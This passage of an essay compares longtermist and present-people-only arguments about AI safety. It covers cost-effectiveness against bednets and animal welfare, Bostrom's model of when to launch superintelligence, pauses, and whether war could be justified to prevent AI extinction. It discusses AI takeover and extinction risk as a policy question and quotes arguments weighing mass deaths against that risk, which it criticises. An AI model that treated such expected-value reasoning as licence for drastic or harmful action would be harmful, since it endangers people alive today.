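| 1% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 5% | $250 | $2,500 | $25,000 |
| 10% | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |

Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures are in the top left corner, where bednets save three times as many present people as AI safety. With the 5% chance from the 2022 survey and the same spending assumption, AI safety saves sixteen times as many as bednets. If $1 billion prevents only 0.01% of catastrophes, bednets save more people even when the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

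Counting 10¹⁴ future lives divides every cost in the table by about 12,500, so even the highest falls to $100. The longtermist argument mainly adds this margin for error. The case based on people alive today requires the risk to be fairly high and the work to be fairly effective, while a longtermist can overestimate each by a factor of a hundred and still prefer AI safety.

Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, tested the claims by Alexander, Nanda and Shulman. He assumed a 10% risk from AI and, following an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that spending $100 million a year would reduce that risk by a hundredth. Over 30 years this comes to $3 billion, or $375 for each present life saved, compared with GiveWell's estimate at the time of $4,500 for global health. Lifland still concludes that the two are too close to call, because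 he thinks such estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

His doubts seem justified. Alexander had argued that real choices are never this close. He valued a one in a million chance of preventing the apocalypse at 7,000 lives, which the best global health charities could save for about $30 million, and he doubted that anyone was asking for that much to reduce the risk by so little. But Greaves and MacAskill based their case for AI safety on cautious figures that put the cost of the same reduction at $100 million, though they meant those figures as a lower limit on what safety work achieves.

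Commenters on Lifland's post raised two further problems. The first billion dollars spent on existential risk may be very effective, but one commenter guessed that later donations would do 10 to 100 times less good, because they add to the tens of billions that others will probably spend. That would raise Lifland's $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500. Another pointed out that the estimates count everyone who would die this century as a present person. By the time a later catastrophe came, many people alive today would have died of other causes, and the rest would have fewer years to lose.

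Contractualism makes the comparison even less favourable to safety work. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, uses contractualism to prioritise very poor people alive now over future people. The objection applies equally to safety work that protects people already alive, because each of them still gains only a tiny reduction in risk.

A modest concern for the future is enough to change many of these results. On Thornley's figure of $9,000, work on existential risk is roughly as cost-effective as malaria prevention for a donor who also counts one later generation of the same size, and more cost-effective for a donor who counts two. Many people who would never call themselves longtermists care about their grandchildren's generation. They may not need to consider the galaxy, or even the year 3000, to prefer work on existential risk, though their case no longer rests only on people alive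 now.

### If animals count

Animal welfare work may be a stronger competitor to AI safety than bednets are. Lifland used an estimate that it is about ten times as cost-effective as global health work, which gives $450 for the equivalent of one human life, close to his figure for AI safety. He calls the estimate especially rough because it depends on how we weigh a chicken's suffering against a person's life. Thornley's example was that the $9,000 that would save one person through work on existential risk could reduce the suffering of about 12.6 million shrimp.

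Animals also complicate the claim that extinction would be bad. Alexander asked whether Lifland's estimate for AI accounted for the possibility that a catastrophe might end all animal suffering forever. Some effective altruists believe that factory farming and wild animal suffering make the world bad on balance today, but that the distant future could be very good. A comment on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* points out that people with this view need some form of longtermism to oppose extinction, since the next few decades alone would give them a reason to welcome it. Most people will find that conclusion monstrous. They can avoid it by giving human lives much more weight than animal suffering, but that is a controversial moral premise too, and the case based on present people was supposed to avoid such premises.

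## Where the two cases recommend different actions

Shulman and Thornley count the people AI might kill, but not the people it might save. A total utilitarian can almost ignore the people saved, because eight billion lives are a tiny share of all the lives in a vast future. Someone who counts only people alive now has to include them, and she may then want advanced AI much sooner than a longtermist does.

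### How fast to build superintelligence

Bostrom described this conflict in 2003. He thought a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed, because cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years. On a person-affecting view, the choice depends on whether anyone alive today could live long enough to enjoy a settled universe. If nobody could, extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a harm he thought broadly comparable to poverty, hunger and disease. But technology forecasts have a poor record, so he thought it unwarranted to put the chance of surviving that long below 1%. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of years could outweigh everything else in a person's life, and people who die of old age before the technology arrives lose that chance.

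Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts numbers on this trade-off. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and successful AI would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a risk x of killing everyone at once, it raises their life expectancy when

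(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below 97%. That limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If AI gave them 60 years instead of 1,400, the limit would fall to 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching, but we could also launch later, when safety research has made AI less dangerous. Bostrom's formula for the best date implies that people alive now should wait as long as the risk is above

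(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is their yearly death rate without superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate with it (1/1,400), and r is how fast research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19%.

A total utilitarian also shouldn't wait forever, but her reason is that something else may destroy humanity first. If b is the yearly chance of that, she should wait until the risk from AI falls to b ÷ (b + r). Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to nearly 7% per century, so her threshold is 0.7%. The table shows the best wait for each of them when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. The last column assumes that AI is the only existential risk and that the future would last a billion years.

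| Risk if we launch today | People alive now | Total utilitarian | Total utilitarian, no other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 4 years | 132 years |
| 5% | None | 19 years | 147 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 32 years | 160 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 41 years | 169 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 45 years | 173 years |

If the risk is between 0.7% and 19%, the total utilitarian should wait, while people alive now should launch immediately. At 20%, both should wait, but at Bostrom's death rate more than half of today's population would die during the total utilitarian's 32-year delay. She would accept a delay of at most ten million years for one percentage point of safety, but she doesn't need to wait that long in this example because research makes AI almost perfectly safe within two centuries.

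The gap is wider if research is slow. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by only 1% of its current level. People alive now gain so little from waiting that they should launch at once, while the total utilitarian should wait about 200 years. But she should not always wait that long. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. In the example above, her threshold for launching rises from 0.7% to 3.5% if the risk falls by 2% a year instead of 10%.

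### How far to trust the shorter wait

Bostrom's constant death rate makes waiting look more costly than it is. At one in 40, about 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to only 62 million a year. At that lower rate, the threshold for people alive now is about 6% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, their best wait is then up to 11 years rather than eight months. (It would be somewhat shorter than 11, because today's people will die at a higher rate as they get older.)

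Other assumptions change the answer less. If people discount their own future years at 3%, the eight-month wait becomes about two and a half years. They should also wait longer if they are cautious about risking the years they already expect to have. A large improvement in quality of life would shorten the wait, as would giving priority to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait.

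Bostrom considers the risk of dying, which is different from the risk of takeover. If a takeover would kill half of humanity and leave everyone else as well off as under friendly AI, people alive now could accept about twice as high a chance of takeover as they could if it would kill everyone. A longtermist would lose the future she wanted either way. The assumption that survivors would do so well seems generous, but the example shows how two people can agree on the chance of takeover and disagree about whether to risk it.

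In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best time to pause is after someone has built AGI but before they deploy it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. He supposes they would make very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and slower progress after that. For people alive now, he often finds it best to get to that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A total utilitarian can agree about pausing at that point, but she would make the pause longer and has much less reason to hurry towards it.

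He adds that none of this amounts to a policy. A badly designed pause could push AI development into secret or military projects, turn into a permanent ban, or let computing power build up until progress resumes in a sudden jump. These problems matter to the total utilitarian too, so a best wait of 32 years doesn't mean she should support any moratorium a government proposes.

Many readers disliked Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls its support for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he reaches 65. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit objected that living people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. A surgeon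 would also ask for the patient's consent, whereas in Bostrom's calculation a planner decides for everyone.

Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view by itself. He was working out its implications because it might be one of the views represented in a "moral parliament". Another commenter cited nuclear waste rules, which are written with the coming centuries in mind, as evidence that people care about later generations. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens. Both points are right, but even a modest concern for humanity's survival could justify waiting years rather than months.

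Commenters also said that the analysis leaves out fates worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. This omission seems serious. If a failed launch could leave people much worse off than dead, the 97% limit is too high, and the best launch date is later for both people alive now and future generations.

### How much present harm to accept

Suppose a war would certainly kill 5% of the world's people but would remove a 5% risk that AI kills everyone. Either way, the expected number of deaths among people alive now is 400 million, so someone who counts only those deaths should be indifferent. On the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives, the AI risk would also prevent an expected five trillion future lives, so a longtermist who simply adds up lives would choose the war.

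If the war would kill 10% of people instead, the first person should prefer the war only if the AI risk is above 10%, while the longtermist should prefer it if the risk is above 0.0008%. They give opposite advice when the risk is between those two figures, as it is in most of the estimates in this debate.

But real governments never face the example's choice between a war with a fixed death toll and a known risk of extinction. Enforcing a ban on AI, for instance, creates some chance of war. That war might only delay AI, and it might also end civilization for good or leave cruel governments in charge. If the war has a 1% chance of destroying humanity's future, a longtermist can justify it only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than one percentage point, however few people it is likely to kill.

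People alive now might also lose the benefits AI could bring them. On Bostrom's assumptions, if superintelligence would have been safe, giving it up permanently would deprive each of them of more than a thousand years of life. Someone who wants only to maximize their life expectancy should then refuse the war unless the risk from AI is above 97%.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on advanced AI, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centres. He wanted governments to put preventing extinction by AI ahead of preventing a full nuclear exchange. Vice covered the essay under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. The headline is fair about how he ranks the two outcomes, but he was asking governments to accept some risk of war to enforce an agreement, not to start a war.

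Preferring a war that leaves survivors to the creation of superintelligence doesn't require longtermism. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, which would be worse than such a war even for people alive now.

A remark he made on Twitter the same month does depend on concern for the future. A user asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that there should be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", with room to spare and a sustainable food supply, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday". He later deleted the remark, reportedly because he worried people would read it as a call for a nuclear first strike.

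Suppose 10,000 people survived such a war. For people alive now, that outcome is barely different from extinction, so the war would be worth fighting only if they were more than 99.999% sure that AI would otherwise kill everyone. For a longtermist, the choice depends on whether the survivors would rebuild. If the survivors had a 50% chance of rebuilding, a longtermist could prefer the war at any AI risk above about 50%.

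### The charge that cosmic stakes excuse atrocities

Emile Torres, a former longtermist, thinks this kind of reasoning is dangerous. In *The fight over a ‘dangerous’ ideology shaping AI debate*, a 2023 report by the news agency AFP published in The Star, Torres says longtermism rests on the kind of principles that people have used to justify mass murder and genocide. Torres thinks the danger comes from combining a utopia of almost infinite value with a morality in which the ends can justify the means.

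Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, object that multiplying even a 1% risk of extinction by all future generations lets us dismiss the human rights of people alive today as unimportant by comparison. They accept that future people matter and that work on present and long-term risks could inform each other, but they reject a calculation in which present harms are always too small to count.

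Longtermists usually reply that good consequences are only one part of morality. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) says he doesn't claim that people should always maximize the good, whatever the means or the personal sacrifice. Greaves and MacAskill's principle also excludes acts that break a serious moral rule. Philosophers call such rules side constraints because they limit how we may pursue a goal, rather than being weighed against it.

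A constraint against killing has to be very strong to outweigh these numbers. Suppose a longtermist thinks killing someone is 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. She would count the 400 million deaths in the first war as 400 billion, but the war would still save five trillion lives in expectation. To reject the war, she would need a factor of at least 12,500 on the restricted estimate, and more than 100 trillion on the main estimate of 10²⁴ lives. In practice, she needs a rule that no number of future lives can override, which is stricter than many non-utilitarians accept.

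A longtermist could also appeal to moral uncertainty. She might find total utilitarianism plausible but give equal weight to a view that forbids killing innocent people. If she then multiplies each view's probability by the stakes under that view, total utilitarianism wins because its stakes are larger. In a moral parliament, each view gets seats according to how plausible she finds it, so larger stakes alone can't decide the outcome. Moral uncertainty is therefore a good safeguard only for longtermists who don't put everything into a single expected-value calculation.

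Longtermists have a practical reply too. A person who is planning an atrocity for the sake of the far future has to be confident that it will work, and the evidence on long-range prediction gives her little reason to be. I

 would expect mass killing to make governments less stable and less willing to cooperate on AI.

Torres's charge is fair against the bare calculation and anyone who acts on it, but less fair as a description of what most longtermist philosophers recommend. Counting only people alive now can lead to the same problem, since a planner who maximized those people's life expectancy could accept a 90% chance of killing them all. One commenter on LessWrong described this as "possibly murdering everyone in a mad bid for immortality".

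### Survival or a better future

Beckstead argued that improving the future if we survive could matter as much as making survival more likely. MacAskill's essays quantify this idea. S is the chance that we avoid both extinction and takeover by AI that creates nothing of value. F is the value of the future if we avoid both, as a fraction of the best we could achieve. The expected value of the future is S × F, as in Beckstead's version.

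MacAskill thinks the chance of survival (S) is above 80% and the value of the future if we survive (F) is below 10% of the best possible. If they were exactly 80% and 10%, ensuring survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best possible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Increasing F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as ensuring survival.

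If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving (S) but would then achieve only 1% of what is possible (F), falling short after survival is almost 10,000 times as large a problem as failing to survive. If S and F are equal, the two problems are equally large, and if F is higher than S, survival is the larger one. Someone who thinks S is 80% and F is 90% should therefore put survival first.

MacAskill argues that F is low because a world could be wonderful by our standards and still fall far short of the best one. Most people would probably guess that F is high. If humanity ended poverty and disease and then prospered for a billion years, it would seem odd to say that we had lost 90% of what was possible. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, the argument works only if the best futures are a very narrow target and people are unlikely to find it or to aim for it. MacAskill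 and Fin Moorhouse defend these claims in essays they wrote together. The low value of F therefore depends on an ethical view in which the best futures are enormously better than very good ones. Anyone who thinks value has an upper limit close to what an ordinary utopia would achieve can reject the low estimate.

The ratio of 36 also compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. If a billion dollars would close 1% of the survival gap, spending it on quality would be better only if it closed at least 0.03% of the quality gap. MacAskill says that the difficulty of making progress is the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable in value. He adds that saving the world may do less good than it seems, because a world that came close to destroying itself is probably also bad at making good decisions.

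A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that if the risk to survival is especially high in the next few years, we should deal with it first and work on quality later. The published reply agreed with the basic point but said people overstate the case for putting off work on quality. An undemocratic government or badly chosen AI values might be in place by the time survival looked secure, and it could be too late to change them.

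Someone who counts only people alive now would nearly always put survival first, and MacAskill accepts that special obligations to present people generally favour survival. She would also support the part of his programme that aims to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power, because that could ruin the lives of people today. She has less reason to care whether people 10,000 years from now make a subtle moral mistake. But if AI gave her a 1,400-year life, she would want society to stay decent for much longer than most voters do now.

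MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia instead of a particular utopia. In a viatopia, existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and society makes its major decisions carefully. This partly answers Torres's worry, since people who admit they don't know what the best future looks like have less excuse for forcing one on everybody else.

### Who will own the stars

MacAskill lists space governance among the promising ways to improve the future if humanity survives. The two cases differ most on whether it is worth working on this year. If star systems are easy to defend, the rules for claiming them might determine who lives in most of the galaxy and how they live.

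Suppose work on these rules has a one in 1,000 chance of making the future 10% better. That increases the future's expected value by one part in 10,000, the same as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 80.008%. On the restricted estimate, this increase is worth about eight billion lives, roughly the number of people alive today. That estimate is an odd one to use here because it excludes space settlement. Any estimate that includes other stars would make the work far more valuable.

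People alive today would gain almost nothing from settling the galaxy if they live normal lifespans. The Milky Way has at least 10¹¹ stars, about a dozen for each person alive today, but none of them could live long enough to visit one. In Bostrom's 2003 argument, they have a stake only if technology could keep them alive until settlement. Even then, how much they would gain is unclear. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money, though he thought advanced technology might provide new ways to turn resources into well-being.

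A longtermist can also doubt whether this work should start now. Nobody can enforce a rule about distant stars, and a country that expects to win the race has no reason to keep a promise to give up most of the galaxy. Talking about who will own space might even encourage countries to race for it. But countries may find it easier to agree on a fair division while none of them knows who will be ahead.

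MacAskill and Moorhouse think it makes sense to leave many problems to aligned superintelligence, but in a passage that Loi and colleagues quote, they warn that some will arise before it can help. Space could be one of them, since the machines Armstrong and Sandberg describe would need only about 31 years to dismantle Mercury, and whoever controls them might soon be impossible for anyone else to stop. A small amount of research on possible rules for space therefore seems worthwhile to a longtermist, but it would be hard to justify to a voter who cares only about people alive today.

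### Decisions on which both cases agree

Both cases support research that makes AI safer, tests that can stop a dangerous launch, and a pause once there is a system to test. Both also favour preventing engineered pandemics, war between great powers, and a permanent dictatorship, at least if people alive today would have to live under the dictatorship. Even the call for a ban on superintelligence may leave some common ground, since Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares seem to want humanity to build it eventually, after a very long delay.

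People who think AI is very dangerous can also agree about whether to launch it today. In the first table, a 50% risk justifies a wait of at least nine years for everyone. The moral disagreement matters most to people who put the risk between 1% and 20%.

Faster safety research would bring the two recommended waits closer together. If the risk starts at 20% and research halves it every year instead of cutting it by a tenth, the best wait is about two and a half years for people alive now and seven and a half for the total utilitarian. The gap between them shrinks from 31 years to five.

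A single safety breakthrough might not help as much. Binder warns that people who value their own survival would take larger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Bostrom's formula shows how this could happen. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, people alive now should wait nine years and launch when it reaches 19%. If a breakthrough cut the risk to 19% tomorrow, they should launch tomorrow. They would gain nine years, but the total utilitarian would face the same 19% risk as without the breakthrough.

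Bostrom agreed with commenters that progress against ageing, if achieved without superintelligence, would justify a longer delay. If ordinary medicine gave people alive today another 200 years on average, the best delay for them at a starting risk of 20% would rise from eight months to almost 16 years. The total utilitarian would welcome the extra time for safety research, even if she would never have funded the medicine for its own sake.
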